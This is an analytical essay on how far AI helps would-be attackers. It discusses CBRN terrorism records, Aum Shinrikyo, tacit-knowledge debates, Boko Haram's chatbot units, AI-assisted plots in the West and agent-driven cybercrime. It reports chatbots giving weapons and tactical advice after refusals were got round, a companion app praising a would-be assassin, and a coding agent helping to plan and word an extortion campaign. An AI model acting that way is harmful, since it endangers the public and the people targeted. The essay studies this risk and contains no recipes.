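The incompetence of known plotters does not show that everyone willing to attack is incompetent, because skilled and unskilled people may attempt attacks at different rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people are willing to bomb a crowd and 100 of them have the necessary skill. If half of the unskilled people overrate themselves and try, but only one in ten of the skilled people does, about 2 per cent of those who try will be skilled. If most unskilled people instead recognise their limits, so that only one in 20 tries, and half of the skilled people try, the figure will be about 53 per cent.

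There are reasons to expect both patterns. Skilled people often have more to lose, and they may judge the risk of capture more accurately. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with a sample of the general population and found that the terrorists were more likely to have criminal convictions, low self-control, a diagnosed mental disorder and no job. They were less likely to have university experience or children. But they were also more likely to have military experience, which could make them more capable. The comparison also leaves out the people who matter most here, those who were willing to attack but never tried.

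Some of those people may hold back because they think they lack the skill. According to Schuurman and colleagues, people usually cannot sustain the drive to carry out an attack unless they think they are able to. Many of the 55 began gathering the means for violence before they had chosen a target, and some may have adapted their intentions to what they could already do. This fits the rational choice perspective, and it means that help could lead to more attempts even if it did not improve the plotters' chances of success.

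A lack of skill cannot explain why attacks with cars and knives are rare. Many people in the United States can also get guns, and about 40 per cent of the firearms in Schuurman and colleagues' cases were not acquired for the attack. Someone who cannot build a bomb can switch to these simpler methods. One man in Mueller and Stewart's cases did so after several failed efforts. He went home and, without any plan, shot at a military recruiting centre three miles from his apartment, killing one person. Poor skill probably made his attack less deadly than he wanted, but did not prevent it.

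## Whether attackers lack skill: chemical and biological weapons

An attacker can easily get a knife, but usually has to make a chemical or biological weapon. If a lack of skill holds attackers back anywhere, it should be with these weapons.

### What the record shows

*Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced START's database of terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, called Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN). The database listed 517 events between 1990 and 2017, including plots that never led to an attack. *Breaking taboos*, a journal article on insurgents, counts 224 of these events as actual uses.

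START has since revised and extended the data. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports 593 events up to June 2024. The table gives how many of these reached an attack or an attempt, calculated from his percentages.

| | All events | Attacks or attempted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 593 | 284 |
| Involving a chemical agent | 456 | 237 |
| Involving a biological agent | 132 | 28 |

Over 35 years, the attacks killed at least 546 people and injured at least 5,845. The true toll is probably higher, since public sources give no death count for 28 of the attacks. By comparison, terrorists using weapons of every kind killed more than 20,300 people in 2019 alone.

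About half of the chemical events reached an attack or an attempt, compared with about one in five of the biological ones. In 51 events, plotters explored both kinds of weapon, and some may have gone ahead with the chemical one. Leaving all 51 out of the biological total raises the biological share to only 35 per cent. Since 2011, every biological attack in the database has involved a toxin, a poison that comes from a living thing and cannot spread from person to person.

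Hardly any biological attacks have killed anyone. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI based on interviews with biosecurity practitioners, Abi Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. In 2001, somebody mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at a US Army laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the person behind the one fatal attack already had the necessary skill. In 1984, a religious group in Oregon spread salmonella to influence a local election. About 750 people fell ill, but nobody died.

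Binder concludes that the people who pursue these weapons generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. START's companion database of 541 individuals does not obviously support him, since 105 of the 148 people whose education it records had at least some university education. However, reporters probably mention a degree more often than the lack of one, and many of the degrees were in fields other than chemistry or biology.

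The same database contains better evidence about how much skill a deadly attack needs. Twelve people acting alone each killed at least five others with CBRN materials, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and START could confirm an advanced education for only one. In START's separate list of criminal cases, offenders often used materials or access they had through their jobs. So a person without much training can sometimes kill several people with a poison, and a lack of skill cannot fully explain why terrorists so rarely do it.

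Organisation and resources seem to matter more as attacks become more sophisticated. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an insurgency, in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Insurgents often have more money than terrorists and a more stable place to work. Their use of chemical weapons has become more sophisticated over the past 40 years, but they have shown very little interest in biological ones. Binder attributes this to their limited technical resources, and possibly also to their judging other weapons more useful.

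### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the will, the money and some of the training, so its failures are a good test of whether execution is hard. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011; second edition with further analysis, 2012). Apparently nobody had questioned the leaders in detail about their biological programme before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had killed people. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, discusses the lessons in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

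By 1995, the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had long predicted an apocalypse, and he decided to hasten it after the cult spent heavily on the 1990 parliamentary elections and won almost no votes. About a dozen members of his inner circle carried out the attacks. The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a doctor.

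Between 1990 and 1993 the cult tried to produce a bacterial toxin and then anthrax, and released the results in and around Tokyo several times. Apparently no one fell ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thinks the most likely reason is that the cult never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Its chemists did make sarin, a nerve agent, and used it to kill people several times. The best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed 13 people and injured thousands. The cult had hoped to bring about the end of the world, so this toll, though terrible, fell far short of its aim.

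Many of the causes lay in how the cult worked. Asahara started and dropped projects on a whim, and his followers gave technical problems little attention. When police arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. It avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that the police would trace the purchases. It went on to large-scale production without evidence that the earlier steps had worked, and it released the material even though its own tests had shown no effect.

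*Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) describes similar problems in the cult's other programmes, where fantasy went unchecked, ideology ruled out some options and the leaders were capricious. Some members travelled to Serbia to look for plans for an earthquake machine in Nikola Tesla's papers. An expert adviser, human or AI, could have pointed out many of the cult's mistakes. But Asahara's followers had already ignored the results of their own tests, so they might have ignored the adviser too.

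Bleek calls the biological failure "over determined", meaning that any one of several obstacles would probably have caused it. Even with a dangerous strain, the cult would have struggled to grow it, to avoid infecting its own members and to spread it effectively. Help with one step would probably not have changed the outcome.

The police did not hinder Aum Shinrikyo. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings in 1993, officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The cult had years to learn from its mistakes, and its leaders kept trying. A group that behaved like this today would probably have much less time, so it would need more skill to get as far.

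Chemical and biological weapons also require different kinds of skill. Danzig said at the launch of the 2011 study that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's chief chemist had a master's degree in the right subject, but the head of its biological programme had trained on viruses and was trying to work with bacteria.

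Asahara decided that the United States had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time, whereas al-Zawahiri believed similar warnings. Bleek advises caution in generalising from Asahara's cult because it was so strange, and a later group could be much less inept.

### State programmes

Governments have had trouble with biological weapons too. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, emphasises two reasons for this in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*: the need for tacit knowledge and the difficulty of managing the organisations that hold it. Living organisms are hard to handle, and knowledge of one kind of biology does not automatically carry over to another. In her view, people who think these weapons are easy to make are judging them by the standard of nuclear weapons, which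 need scarce materials that biological weapons do not.

The Soviet anthrax and smallpox weapons are her best examples. A research institute designed them, and other facilities had to produce them. Those facilities received samples and extensive written protocols, but they also needed the know-how of the people who had written the protocols. The staff were professionals with government support, so their difficulties are better evidence of the limits of written instructions than the failures of amateur bomb-makers are.

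The comparison with terrorists is imperfect because the Soviet Union wanted weapons that it could make in bulk, store and use in a war, and a terrorist needs far less. A lone attacker also avoids the rivalries and secrecy rules that hamper a large programme, although he has no colleagues to ask. How much AI could help him depends largely on how the Soviet designers passed their know-how to the factories. If they could explain it in conversation, a good AI model might be able to explain it too, but a model that only writes text would help less if they had to demonstrate it at the bench.

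### How many people could do it

Two experts estimated for Olvera how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. They were Matt Sharkey of RAND and Michael Montague, the biologist who argued that nobody can predict whether a new organism would spread. Both started with a large group of people who work in biology and removed those who lacked something necessary.

| | Sharkey | Montague |
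|---|---|---|
| Starting group | about 100,000 academics and doctoral students | 400,000–700,000, including industry scientists and technicians |
| Basic skill in genetic laboratory work | 75% | no separate cut |
| Access to the right equipment | 20–30% | 10% |
| Know the hardest step or could work it out | about 33% | 10% |
| Long-term laboratory access without supervision | no cut | 1% |
| People left | 5,000–7,500 | 40–70 |

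Olvera reports Sharkey's result as 6,000 to 10,000, apparently because she applies the equipment cut to the whole 100,000. Sharkey also thinks adding the private sector could raise the number by half or even triple it, which would bring the top of the range to 30,000.

The final estimates differ by a factor of about 100, almost entirely because of one assumption. Montague thinks the project would take hundreds of days and that only one person in 100 could work that long unnoticed. Without this assumption, his estimate would be 4,000 to 7,000 people, very close to Sharkey's. Applying it to Sharkey's figures would leave 50 to 75. The other differences almost cancel out, because Montague is stricter about equipment and knowledge but starts with four to seven times as many people.

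The disputed assumption is about supervision. According to Olvera, the experts disagreed about whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night, and about how difficult the hardest step is. In Cohen and Felson's terms, a colleague who notices is a capable guardian, and scientific advice from an AI model does not remove that guardian. But someone with enough money could build a private laboratory, as Aum Shinrikyo did, and then Montague's cut would not apply.

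AI could affect the knowledge cut more directly. If everyone who passed the other cuts learned the hardest step from a model, Sharkey's estimate would triple and Montague's would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700. Even these figures leave out most of the people Karnofsky worries about, because neither starting group includes novices without laboratory training.

We cannot tell from the record of attacks which estimate is right. At the invented rate used earlier, one willing person in a million, a group of 10,000 capable people would contain 0.01 willing ones on average, and a group of 50 would contain even fewer, so we should expect almost no attacks in either case.

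### Whether tacit knowledge is still a barrier

Olvera's second essay, *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that finding instructions is easier than carrying them out. Published protocols have existed for decades, but biologists learn the way plumbers and surgeons do, by working beside someone experienced and failing repeatedly. A protocol may tell the reader to handle a sample gently without explaining how gently, and a beginner who ruins the sample may not know what went wrong. Contamination is worse in biology than in chemistry because an unwanted organism can multiply.

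One reader who had worked with DNA found this slightly exaggerated. The reader wrote that most of the tasks require ordinary coordination, and that first-year students learn to deal with several of the measurement problems Olvera describes. The reader also called Aum Shinrikyo a case of freakish incompetence that might not recur.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, want safety assessments to stop assuming that tacit knowledge protects us. As *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains, they define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people cannot easily put into words. They then break it down into separate capabilities and argue that a model can describe each one in words.

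Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training but built a working bomb with information from the internet. He had to obtain materials, choose between alternatives and solve unexpected problems, and he kept a record of the work. They consider this work more complex than the laboratory manipulations scientists use on animal viruses. They also asked three AI models from 2024 about recreating poliovirus and report that all three gave accurate guidance.

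Breivik's case shows that a persistent amateur can sometimes do without a teacher. One case can't establish how often that happens, and bombs that worked were rare in Mueller and Stewart's American cases. Breivik's work was also chemistry, and if Danzig is right, written instructions help most in chemistry. The bomb killed eight of Breivik's 77 victims, and the other 69 died in his shooting attack.

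Bleek adds that Breivik's manifesto advocated biological weapons, anthrax in particular, but that there is no evidence he ever obtained any. This makes the case more ambiguous, because the amateur who best supports Brent and McKelvey's argument about skill had thought of a biological attack and used a bomb and guns instead. He may have judged a biological attack too difficult or preferred the other weapons.

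The tests with AI models have a different weakness, which is that they covered only the quality of the advice, and no novice followed it in a laboratory. A beginner can read a perfect description of how to ride a bicycle and still fall off. Brent and McKelvey's definition of tacit knowledge also makes their conclusion too easy to reach, because anything a model describes no longer counts as tacit, whether or not the reader can do it. AI models have improved so much since 2024 that the accuracy of the advice is now the least doubtful part of the argument.

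*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites Brent and McKelvey's argument but concludes from controlled laboratory studies that tacit knowledge and physical work remain substantial barriers. That evidence is also open to dispute. In a 2025 trial, novices with AI did not do significantly better overall than novices with only the internet, but *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) attributes part of this result to wrong advice from the models.

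Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak make a more useful distinction in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in October 2026. They think people use “tacit knowledge” for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole protocol takes weeks or months, learning to adapt one to new conditions takes months or years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. The three also point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, so the basic skills can hardly be rare.

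The distinction explains much of the disagreement. Many of Olvera's examples are skills that students pick up quickly, while the Soviet case concerns knowledge that specialists had built up over years. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic skills. If so, an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. But if an attacker is likely to run into a failure that no manual covers, he needs an expert or a model that can reason like one.

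Aum Shinrikyo is some evidence against the view that basic skills are enough. A member with doctoral training in virology presumably had those skills, and he failed for years. But poor management could also explain his failure, so it doesn't show how much expertise a competent group would need.

### Skill or choice

Attackers may also avoid these weapons because other weapons suit them better. Olvera's practitioners consider biological weapons poor tools for almost any real-world aim. An attacker cannot control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and vaccinating his own side would reveal his plan. Guns and bombs are cheaper, quicker and more predictable. Olvera adds that AI also makes bombings and cyberattacks easier, so it may not change which weapon an attacker prefers.

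This reasoning fits groups that have a cause and supporters to lose, but it fits Aum Shinrikyo poorly, since a group that wants an apocalypse may not care who gets infected. Olvera also warns that economic upheaval could produce new kinds of attackers. And if AI made every method easier, attackers could do more harm without changing their preferences.

Terrorists rarely use chemicals to kill a few people, probably more by choice than for lack of skill. Criminals with no advanced training have carried out such attacks, and terrorists who want a similar death toll have usually chosen guns or bombs. For biological attacks meant to kill many people, skill has clearly mattered once someone decided to try. Bleek counts only two known non-state attempts to make biological weapons and spread them through the air, one by Aum Shinrikyo and one by the sender of the anthrax letters. The cult had money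 but no experience with bacteria, and it failed. The letters killed people, and the man the FBI blamed had worked with anthrax for years. These are only two cases, but they are what we would expect if skill were scarce.

Choice and skill are hard to separate, because people choose partly according to what they think they can do. Binder reports that plotters abandoned 32 CBRN plots, 12 of which led to a conventional plot. One British couple planned to use a poison before turning to a bomb. Someone who considered a CBRN weapon before carrying out a conventional attack could look as if they simply preferred conventional weapons. Binder thinks many attackers may have done this, though nobody has shown it.

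Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that a lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has, because wanting to cause harm takes no special knowledge. But that motivation could still be rare. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, says that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "they're busy".

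The few attackers who do want a catastrophe matter most when judging what AI could change. According to Chan and colleagues, lone attackers who get advice from AI are still limited by their expertise and by the physical work, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to carry out the advice. Better advice could therefore make a group as determined as Aum Shinrikyo much more dangerous. But the cult disregarded its own test results, which is a reason to doubt that advice would help every such group.

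## What attackers have used AI for

Armed groups today can ask a chatbot for technical advice, which Aum Shinrikyo had to get from its own members. The best-documented case is Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian government since 2009. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's network, and JAS. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a field study of how both factions use AI.

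Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade, but she told a broadcaster quoted in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she still had to build a lot of trust before people opened up.

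The interviewees mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Nearly everything they described happened in 2023 and 2024, and eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that only one interviewee could speak about 2025. The models they used were therefore much weaker than current ones.

### Dedicated units

Both factions set up special teams to use AI. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts their size at five to 20 people. CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that the factions chose trusted members from senior operational and technical roles, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and instead passed questions up to a commander or the AI team, which consulted a chatbot and sent back an answer.

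The factions learned this from outsiders. A former commander told Juelich that dozens of members watched a big screen while foreign trainers, whom they called "the white guys", showed them how to use chatbots. Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that the trainers probably came from the Islamic State's network. They also supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. Chatbots sometimes refused to answer, but the former members considered the refusals manageable.

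The table sorts the uses they described by step of the attack chain.

| Step | Reported uses of AI |
|---|---|
| Choosing a method | Ideas for attacks, how many fighters to send |
| Weapons | Identifying captured equipment, repairing guns, making bombs more powerful, improving drones |
| Other preparation | Attack plans, logistics, vehicle repairs |
| Staying undetected | Advice on operational security |
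| The attack itself | Changes of tactics during the fighting |
| Afterwards | Reviews of what went wrong |

Most of these uses belong to execution. None is about intent, because the people asking the questions had already joined an armed group.

Most of the examples in the press accounts are troubleshooting rather than brainstorming, though the accounts include no count of each kind of question. The members asked for help with a captured weapon they could not operate, a bomb that was too weak or a fortification they could not cross. In Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Juelich calls AI an "operational assistant" for everyday problems. The New York Times listed brainstorming ideas for attacks among the uses, alongside designing explosives and repairing weapons, in a passage excerpted by the link blog skybrian. People may remember problems that AI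 solved more readily than ideas they discarded, so the examples probably understate brainstorming somewhat.

One example falls between the two. A former fighter recalled that the group once lost 60 of the 200 men it sent on an attack. He said AI helped the group learn that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense. Small, well-coordinated units are an old military idea, so the chatbot seems to have helped the group choose better among known methods, which is the kind of ideation that attackers have most often lacked.

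### Motorcycles and trenches

ISWAP fighters on motorcycles attacked a Nigerian military base, but the trenches around it stopped them. A former member said they got the idea of jumping the trenches from a film in which motorcycles jumped over bridges, and used AI to learn how to do it. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026), 18 fighters reportedly died in training, eight mastered the jump, and the fighters crossed the trenches in a later assault. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* gives the same numbers.

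The idea came from the film, years before chatbots existed. AI later helped the fighters work out how to turn the stunt into something they could do, but they still had to acquire the skill by practising. If these 26 men were everyone who trained, more than two-thirds of them died. Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." But this group had AI and still went through deadly trial and error.

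We can't tell whether the advice was bad or saved lives in an extremely dangerous exercise. Either way, only a group with many fighters could keep going after such losses. Someone acting alone would most likely have died on an early attempt, before reaching the base.

The success also seems to have been limited. The database's editors think the later assault was probably the one on the town of Kukawa on 25 November 2024, because a Nigerian newspaper reported that fighters on motorcycles had crossed the trenches there. The newspaper did not mention AI, and it reported that the state governor had hailed the army's "decisive defeat" of Boko Haram in the town. If the editors have the right battle, the fighters crossed the trenches but still lost, as one would expect when every step of an attack has to succeed.

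### Memory, translation and the missing comparison

The interviewees were describing events from months or years earlier. The exact gap is unclear because accounts differ on when Juelich interviewed them. The Washington Examiner dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them mostly to 2023 and 2024, but those look like the dates of the events the interviewees described. Former members may also exaggerate the role of an exciting new technology, or find it easier to say that AI improved a bomb than to say that they improved it themselves.

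The way the units worked makes it even harder to tell how much AI contributed. An ordinary fighter who received advice from the AI team could not know how much of it came from a chatbot and how much from the bomb-maker who typed the question. Most people in the region speak Hausa, Kanuri or another local language, so some of the English quotations are probably translations, which may have blurred the distinction further. "AI told us" could therefore mean anything from a complete set of instructions to a hint that confirmed what an expert already suspected.

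Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find. That makes it more likely that the group used AI in this way, but it is of little help in estimating how much the group benefited.

Measuring uplift would require knowing how the same factions would have done without AI, which nobody can observe. They had experienced commanders, foreign experts and the internet before they had chatbots. The foreign trainers who taught them to use AI could have spent the same sessions teaching them about weapons. According to HSToday, AI skills are spreading between armed groups along the routes that have long carried knowledge of weapons, drones and tactics.

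HSToday also reports that the study does not measure how much AI improved the factions' capabilities, or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International goes further, treating the findings as evidence of uplift. It quotes the report's claim that parallel improvements "enabled complex operations" that no single improvement could have made possible. This fits the idea that constraints multiply, but interviews alone cannot separate AI's effect from that of new drones, better training or a weaker opponent.

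The factions' behaviour is better evidence that AI helped them. They paid for subscriptions, assigned some of their most skilled people to the work and restricted who could use it. They were fighting a war and presumably would not have continued to invest in a useless tool. Juelich told the news agency AFP that the step-by-step instructions and the ability to ask specific questions were new. But Aum Shinrikyo also spent heavily on programmes that did not work, so a group's investment in a tool is weak evidence that the tool works.

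The members still asked only about conventional weapons. Some told Juelich that the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, and some were open to using them, but neither faction has managed to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is consistent with the AI models of 2024 being unable to help enough with such weapons, but also with the group never having seriously asked.

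Boko Haram is probably not the only such group. DW reports that researchers believe JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, has used AI to help modify drones. The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory of "lethal empowerment" would predict this. As Broekaert and Clarke summarise it, violent extremists adopt new technologies that are cheap, simple to use, easy to conceal and available in shops, and chatbots largely fit that description.

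### Plots in Europe and North America

Attackers in Western countries are mostly individuals or small cells who have no team to consult AI for them. In October 2026 the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, which analyses twelve AI-assisted plots in Europe and North America. The paper also gives a minimum of eleven plots since the beginning of 2025.

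ICCT selected plots in which generative AI may have helped with preparing violence, and excluded cases where it was used only for propaganda. For example, police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, and alleged that he had used AI in the suspected planning. Such an allegation establishes at most that a suspect consulted a chatbot, not what he learned or whether he could have carried out an attack.

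*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025), an earlier review, gives a better idea of what plotters used AI for. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, they used commercial AI tools to speed up learning, research and planning, to visualise scenarios and to get interactive, step-by-step guidance. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that her own research had found similar "operational assistance", including surveillance, target selection and basic bomb-making guidance. Target selection is part of ideation as defined here, so plotters have used AI for both ideation and execution, but they seem to use it mainly for execution.

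Twelve plots are few compared with all terrorism in these countries. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 attacks in the European Union in 2025, including failed and foiled ones. ASIS International reports that the total was down from 58 in 2024, even though Broekaert and Webber found that AI use in plots rose significantly in 2025. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 official reports from counter-terrorism and intelligence services in 23 EU countries, most of them published in 2025, and concludes that the threat had persisted but not fundamentally changed. AI could have made some plots more dangerous without affecting these totals, but it evidently did not cause a surge in attacks.

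The true number of AI-assisted plots is surely higher than twelve. Investigators mostly learn that a suspect used a chatbot by searching the suspect's devices or obtaining records from an AI company, and their findings may not become public until a trial. The sample therefore probably leaves out the more careful plotters.

AI also turns up in more plots simply because people now ask chatbots about recipes, homework and medical symptoms, and someone planning an attack will often ask one about that too. A decade ago, that person would have used a search engine, and few people would have called the result a search-assisted attack. The number of plots involving AI therefore reflects the spread of chatbots as much as the help they give attackers.

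Three bombings in 2025 show how little we can conclude from records of attackers' AI use. On New Year's Day, a US Army soldier blew up a rented truck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, shooting himself just before the explosion. Seven other people had minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and about where to buy some of what he needed. The sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the answers repeated publicly available information. The soldier was in the special forces, so he may not have needed the help.

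In May, a man died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four others. According to the US government's complaint against an alleged accomplice, the bomber had researched explosives with an AI chat application, and the accomplice had shipped him large quantities of a chemical for making them. If so, the bomber got information from the AI but still needed another person for the materials.

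The third was a deadly car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi in November. India's National Investigation Agency identified the driver as a doctor. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. The finding comes from Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors terrorist use of the internet, rather than from a court. Even if it is correct, an educated group with several members had other ways to find such information.

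Computer Weekly reports that Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, expected gains from AI to be "incremental rather than dramatic" and more relevant to lone attackers than to organised groups. His prediction of incremental gains has held up fairly well so far, and CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also predicts a cumulative effect rather than a revolutionary one. His prediction about lone attackers looks doubtful, because the most extensive use on record is by an organised group. Organised groups are better placed to act on AI's advice, even though lone attackers may need it more.

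Published cases offer little evidence that AI gives attackers new methods. The cases above involve bombs, guns and a film stunt. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* treats developing innovative attack methods as a theoretical use of AI. Prompt tests such as Tech Against Terrorism's measure what chatbots will answer, so they don't show what attackers think to ask.

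### Chatbots and the will to attack

A chatbot could also affect whether someone wants to attack and stays committed to it. In the best-known case, which predates ChatGPT, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with an AI companion on the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. In 2023, a judge sentenced him to nine years.

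Chail had already looked for jobs that would bring him close to the royal family, and he was suffering from psychosis by the time of the attack, so the companion probably did not give him the idea or the original wish. It may have helped him persist by approving of a plan that almost any friend would have opposed. In the formula, that would raise r, the share of people who go on to make an attempt, rather than N. We can't know whether he would have given up without the companion.

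This kind of influence would build up over a long conversation, so a test that asks one dangerous question would miss it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), a study of chatbots and AI companions, recommends safety tests with longer, escalating conversations. It also recommends responses that go beyond refusing to answer or closing an account. Longer tests can show that a chatbot encourages violent ideas. To learn whether it makes people more willing to act on those ideas, researchers would have to follow real users, because they could not ethically try to radicalise people.

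Experiments in the opposite direction are easier to justify. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. So a chatbot can shift beliefs that people usually defend stubbornly. But believing a conspiracy theory is very different from being willing to kill. The participants had also agreed to the conversation, whereas someone who seeks encouragement can choose a companion chatbot that provides it.

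AI could also give people new motives to attack, which would increase N even if every chatbot refused to discuss violence. ICCT cites research suggesting that job losses and social isolation linked to AI may produce new grievances, and that data centres and the heads of AI companies could become targets. So far there are individual cases and plausible mechanisms, but no good estimate of how many people AI has made more or less willing to attack.

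### Cybercrime, where AI can do the work

In all of these physical attacks, people had to carry out the AI's suggestions themselves. They bought the chemicals, repaired the guns and rode the motorcycles. In cybercrime, an AI agent (a model that can operate software by itself) can do many of the steps.

In an early case that Anthropic described in August 2025, a criminal used the company's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money for not publishing it. The agent helped with the break-ins and helped decide which data to take, how much to demand and how to word the threats. One person could therefore hand over parts of both ideation and execution without learning how to do them.

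On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

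Figures from Japan suggest how large the increase may be. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from under seven to 52.

Part of that jump may come from how companies report breaches. If criminals break into one firm that stores data for hundreds of others, each customer may file its own report. A single weakness in widely used software can have the same effect. Breach reports also rarely reveal what tools the attacker used, so the common belief that many of these breaches involved AI is hard to check. The figures are good evidence that reported breaches rose sharply, but weaker evidence that AI caused all of the rise.

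### Where willing offenders are plentiful

The most natural explanation for the rise in cyberattacks is that many people already wanted to carry them out and knew roughly how, but were limited by the time and skill required. When AI reduced both, they carried out more attacks. The methods were already familiar, so the rise did not require new ideas. It probably did not require a sudden increase in the number of people willing to commit crimes either, although easier crime may have attracted some.

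Skill was already less of an obstacle in cybercrime than outsiders might expect, because criminals could buy it from one another. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier et al., 2020) found that much of the work behind this market was tedious administration, such as keeping servers running and dealing with customers, and that boredom was one reason people quit. The study predates today's AI models, but it suggests that an agent that does dull work without tiring can help experienced offenders as well as beginners, an effect that a test of expert knowledge would miss.

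The formula used so far must also include the number of attempts each offender makes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 criminals each try to break into ten organisations a month and succeed once in 100 attempts, which gives 100 successes a month. If agents let each of them try 50 organisations a month, they will have 500 successes, even if the chance of success per attempt does not improve and nobody has a new idea.

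Someone who attacks a crowd usually gets only one attempt, because he then dies or goes to prison. So however well attacks are carried out, there can't be many more successful attacks than people who attempt them, and an AI that did all the planning would not remove this limit. Cybercriminals have no comparable limit, since they lose little when a break-in fails and can try the next target within seconds.

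Learning is also easier when failure has few consequences. A program either gets into a computer system or doesn't, and an agent can use the result to adjust its next attempt. Bomb-makers and the ISWAP motorcyclists learned from failures that could kill them. An attacker with a biological weapon might not find out why it failed, which happened repeatedly to Aum Shinrikyo.

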